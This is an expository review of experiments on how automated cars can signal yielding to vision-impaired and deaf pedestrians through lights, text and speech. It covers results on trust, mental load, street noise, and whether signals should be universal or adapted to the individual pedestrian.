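Many people with impaired vision try to use the sight they have, so a light can still be useful to them. *Vision-impaired individuals estimate the arrival time of approaching vehicles surprisingly accurately* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2025) reports that people with age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, judged when a car would reach them almost as accurately as people with normal vision. Reading a word on a car's bumper is harder than judging when the car will arrive, so this finding favours large, high-contrast lights over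 text.

### Longer messages and mental load

Colley and colleagues then tested speech in virtual reality with 25 sighted people and 8 people with impaired vision, 7 of whom were blind. Strips on the floor marked the kerb for those who couldn't see it. Participants crossed in front of two automated cars. In four conditions, one or both cars said either "Cross" or "I'm stopping, you can cross". In a fifth, neither car spoke. Every car made an artificial electric-car sound throughout.

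Longer messages reduced mental load (p = 0.02), and so did having both cars speak (p = 0.003). On a 20-point scale, average load fell from 6.31 when neither car spoke to 3.89 when both gave the long message. Participants also found the long message easier to understand and less ambiguous. It may take less effort because someone who hears only "Cross" still has to work out whether the car is stopping. One sighted participant said the long message gave "double protection".

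The long message gave people more time to notice it and also added the car's intention to the instruction, so the design can't show which of these helped. Repeating "Cross" for as long as the full sentence lasted would have separated the two. Three-quarters of the participants were sighted, so the average fall in mental load mostly reflects people who could see the cars. The ratings of control are clearer evidence of a particular benefit for people with impaired vision. They felt more in control with the long message, whereas sighted people felt about the same with either (p = 0.02 for the difference in pattern).

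The workshop participants had proposed that a single car with knowledge of all the traffic should give spoken messages on behalf of every car, an idea the researchers called an "omniscient narrator". In virtual reality, people felt safer when both cars gave messages, and their average trust was higher (3.98 out of 5, against 3.66 when only one did). With only one message, some did not realise that the silent car would stop too. But when both cars gave messages, one participant thought he heard an echo, and another heard only one message because the cars arrived at the same moment.

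None of the cars had an added visual signal, so the experiment supports using speech as the audible part of a combined signal, but it did not test such a signal. Ten of the sighted participants said they wanted a visual signal as well.

### Light, text and speech for deaf pedestrians

Deaf pedestrians communicate with drivers more deliberately than other pedestrians do. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* cites a field study by Pecchini and Giuliani in which deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers and used gestures to get them to slow down. A driverless car has no driver to return eye contact or respond to gestures, so its visual signals have more to replace for deaf pedestrians than for others.

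The researchers began with two focus groups of six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists in accessibility, vehicle design or related fields. The participants watched videos of six visual designs and ranked them from 1 (best) to 6. A light bar came first with an average rank of 2.25, followed by text (2.50), a pedestrian symbol (2.58), a projection on the road (3.42) and a smile (4.75). A light that pointed at the pedestrian and followed them across came last (5.50).

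The groups wanted several visual forms together, so that a colour-blind person could rely on the text and a dyslexic person could rely on the light. They also asked for sound, mainly for people who can't see well.

Thirty-two people, 16 of them deaf or hard of hearing, crossed a virtual street on a walking platform. Nine ordinary cars and one automated car used the near lane, and only the automated car stopped. Depending on the condition, it showed no visual signal, a pulsing light band, the band with the words "SLOWING" and "STOPPED", or the band with a standing and then a walking figure. In half the conditions, a voice also said "I'm deaccelerating" and then "I'm stopped", once each.

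The table gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared. By the usual convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one.

| Outcome | Visual signal | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.274 | 0.088 |
| Usefulness | 0.375 | 0.114 |
| Perceived safety | 0.350 | 0.091 |
| Time to step into the road | 0.075 | Not significant |

Visual signals had large effects on the ratings, and speech had medium effects. On a scale from −3 to +3, perceived safety rose from 0.27 without a visual signal to 2.12 with the light band with text. Speech raised it from 1.17 to 1.68. Only visual signals made people step out earlier, by up to about a second.

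The experiment included every combination, so it can also show how much speech added to each visual signal. These are the usefulness ratings, on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Visual signal | Without speech | With speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Light band | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Light band and text | 1.44 | 1.59 |
| Light band and symbol | 1.39 | 1.56 |

Speech made a significant difference only when there was no visual signal. Speech alone was rated nearly as useful as the light band alone. When the car displayed text, speech added very little, and satisfaction ratings did not rise (1.39 without speech, 1.34 with it). The greater effect of speech without a visual signal fits the access argument fairly well. But these participants could still see the car braking, so the result is weaker evidence about pedestrians who can't.

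Overall, the ratings of deaf and hard-of-hearing participants did not differ significantly from those of hearing participants. With no visual signal, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants felt less safe, with an average rating of −0.07 against 0.60, but with the light band and symbol the averages were similar, at 2.07 and 1.95. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants also looked at the car for longer, 4.95 seconds against 3.32. The researchers suspect they were being more cautious, though age could be part of the reason, because they were on average 20 years older than the hearing participants.

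Only 9 of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants could hear the speech properly. The effect of speech on ratings did not differ significantly between them and the 16 hearing participants, but groups this small provide only weak evidence that both benefited equally. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rated how necessary each kind of signal was, giving visual signals an average of 6.44 out of 7 and speech 4.31. The hearing group's averages were closer, at 5.88 and 5.06.

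None of the four participants who used sign language could make out the spoken words from sound alone. Two heard a sound but understood it only when they could match it to the text on the display. "I could hear that it said stopped and that helped me go", one said. For these two, the text made the speech intelligible as well as providing an alternative to it.

The other two heard nothing while crossing. When the researchers replayed the message through a headset afterwards, one of them could hear it. The researchers suspect that concentrating on the road had made this person miss the sound. If so, pedestrians who are watching the road may be less able to notice sounds than Wickens's theory suggests.

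### What street noise changed

In Xu and colleagues' study, every car had a light band and text, combined with a bell, speech or no added sound. The speech was "I'm stopping" followed by "I'm stopped", and every car also made tyre noise and an artificial electric-car sound. The street was either quiet, with people talking at about 58 decibels, or loud, with a market and a building site at about 70. All 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants wore hearing aids or implants.

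The averages in the table cover both noise levels. Those with one decimal place are estimates from the overall averages and the group sizes.

| Rating and group | No added sound | Bell | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5), hearing | 3.36 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Trust, deaf or hard of hearing | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Usefulness (−2 to +2), hearing | 0.04 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Usefulness, deaf or hard of hearing | −0.2 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
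| Perceived safety (−3 to +3), hearing | 0.96 | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| Perceived safety, deaf or hard of hearing | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The paper gives the bell's overall safety average as 1.15. This is probably a misprint, because the averages for the two noise levels imply about 1.5. The estimate in the table uses the higher figure.

All of the hearing group's gains were statistically significant, but none of the deaf or hard-of-hearing group's were. Xu and colleagues give no effect sizes, but by a rough calculation the hearing group's gains were 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations for the bell and 0.6 to 1.1 for speech. The added sound therefore mainly helped people who could already see and hear the car. With only 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit for them. Their opinions varied, and only 4 of the 11 ranked the car without an added sound last, compared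 with 24 of the 25 hearing participants.

Xu and colleagues recommend combined signals so that people who miss one part can rely on the other. That may well be right, but their experiment doesn't test it, because every yielding car had the same visual signal, participants were watching for it, and no condition used sound alone. The study measures what sound adds for an attentive person who already has a light and text. It can't show whether sound can replace a light that someone has missed, or how much the light contributed. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* does include speech without a visual signal, but its participants were also attentive and sighted. A direct test would need people who can't see the light, or who are looking elsewhere when it comes on.

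Noise made crossing feel worse but did not change when people stepped out or where they looked. Average trust fell from 3.73 on the quiet street to 3.55 on the loud one, and perceived safety fell from 1.59 to 1.19. Mental load rose from 4.44 to 5.78 on a 21-point scale.

Speech lost most of its advantage in the loud street, even though all 25 hearing participants could still hear it. In the quiet street, perceived safety averaged 2.00 with speech and about 1.1 without an added sound, compared with 1.24 and about 1.0 in the loud street. Speech also reduced mental load from 5.53 to 3.81 in the quiet street, but in the loud street the load was about 6 with or without it.

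Of the 11 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, 9 could hear the bell in the quiet street and 6 could hear it in the loud one. Ten could hear the speech in the quiet street and 5 in the loud one, although some of them caught only part of the message. In the loud street, 4 heard only the bell, 3 heard only the speech, 2 heard both and 2 heard neither. A car that gave both sounds might therefore have reached 9 people there, compared with 6 for the bell alone.

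The degree of hearing loss didn't fully explain which signals participants heard. Three people's hearing aids filtered out the bell as background noise, whereas some aids are designed to amplify speech. But one participant pointed out that people with high-frequency hearing loss would struggle with a high-pitched voice, and two suggested a deeper one. Some people also caught only part of a phrase. A pedestrian who hears just "stop" from "I'm stopped" could take it as an order to stay on the kerb.

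Both signals were also fairly quiet, averaging about 65 decibels at 2 metres. A real sound of that level would fade to about 51 decibels at 10 metres, below the noise of even the quiet street. Louder signals might have worked better, but they would also mean more noise for everyone nearby.

### One signal for everyone, or signals for each person

If every car used the same standard signal, pedestrians would not have to reveal a disability, carry a device or depend on the car to recognise what they need. They would also not have to learn a different pattern for each manufacturer, which the workshop participants feared. The signal would also reach people who have no disability but are distracted.

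A signal meant for everyone can still exclude some people. In their 2026 experiment with pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, Colley and colleagues chose a light band partly because it needs no language and so suits children and non-native speakers, but a blind person cannot use it. Text also excludes some people, including sign-language users for whom English is not a preferred language. A combined signal excludes fewer people, but the experiment with street noise suggests that no single sound would make it include everyone.

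People with different impairments also want different wording. The workshop participants wanted the car to tell them "you can cross", because they are used to relying on such advice from sighted people. The focus groups in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* opposed crossing advice, and one specialist said, "The choice has to be down to the pedestrian". The message "I'm stopping" would satisfy the focus groups, but a blind pedestrian would still have to find out whether the other lane was clear. The workshop participants accepted this shorter message when a human-driven car was approaching, because the automated car couldn't predict what that driver would do. They would therefore often get only the shorter message in mixed traffic.

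Message length is another point of conflict. Long messages helped in the 2020 experiment, but Xu and colleagues note that they give a hard-of-hearing listener more to miss. A short sentence, repeated with pauses, might suit both groups. Xu and colleagues repeated their spoken messages but didn't compare this with a single announcement, and five hearing participants found the half-second gaps too short.

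Adapting the signal to the person could avoid some of these compromises. One workshop participant wanted a car to respond when it recognised a cane or a badge. Colley and colleagues worry that singling people out could stigmatise them, but suggest that a car might detect when someone with impaired vision is trying to cross alone. A deaf participant in the experiment with 32 people instead suggested a vibrating bracelet or watch, which would also work in a noisy street. The workshop participants, however, objected on principle to making disabled people buy and carry more equipment.

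The case for adapting signals to individual pedestrians is stronger for sound than for light. A car can show everyone a light and text without making any noise, so it doesn't need to detect who is deaf. Sound disturbs everyone in earshot, and over 20% of Europeans already live with harmful levels of transport noise, according to a European Environment Agency report that both 2026 papers cite. This is a good reason to save long or loud messages for the people who need them.

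However, detection will sometimes fail. Many people with poor sight don't carry a cane, and a car that stayed silent until it recognised one would again leave them without a signal they could use. It would be safer for every yielding car to show a light and text and play a short spoken message, then play a longer or louder one when it detects someone who may need it. If detection failed, that person would still get the basic message. None of these experiments compared such a system with a fixed signal.
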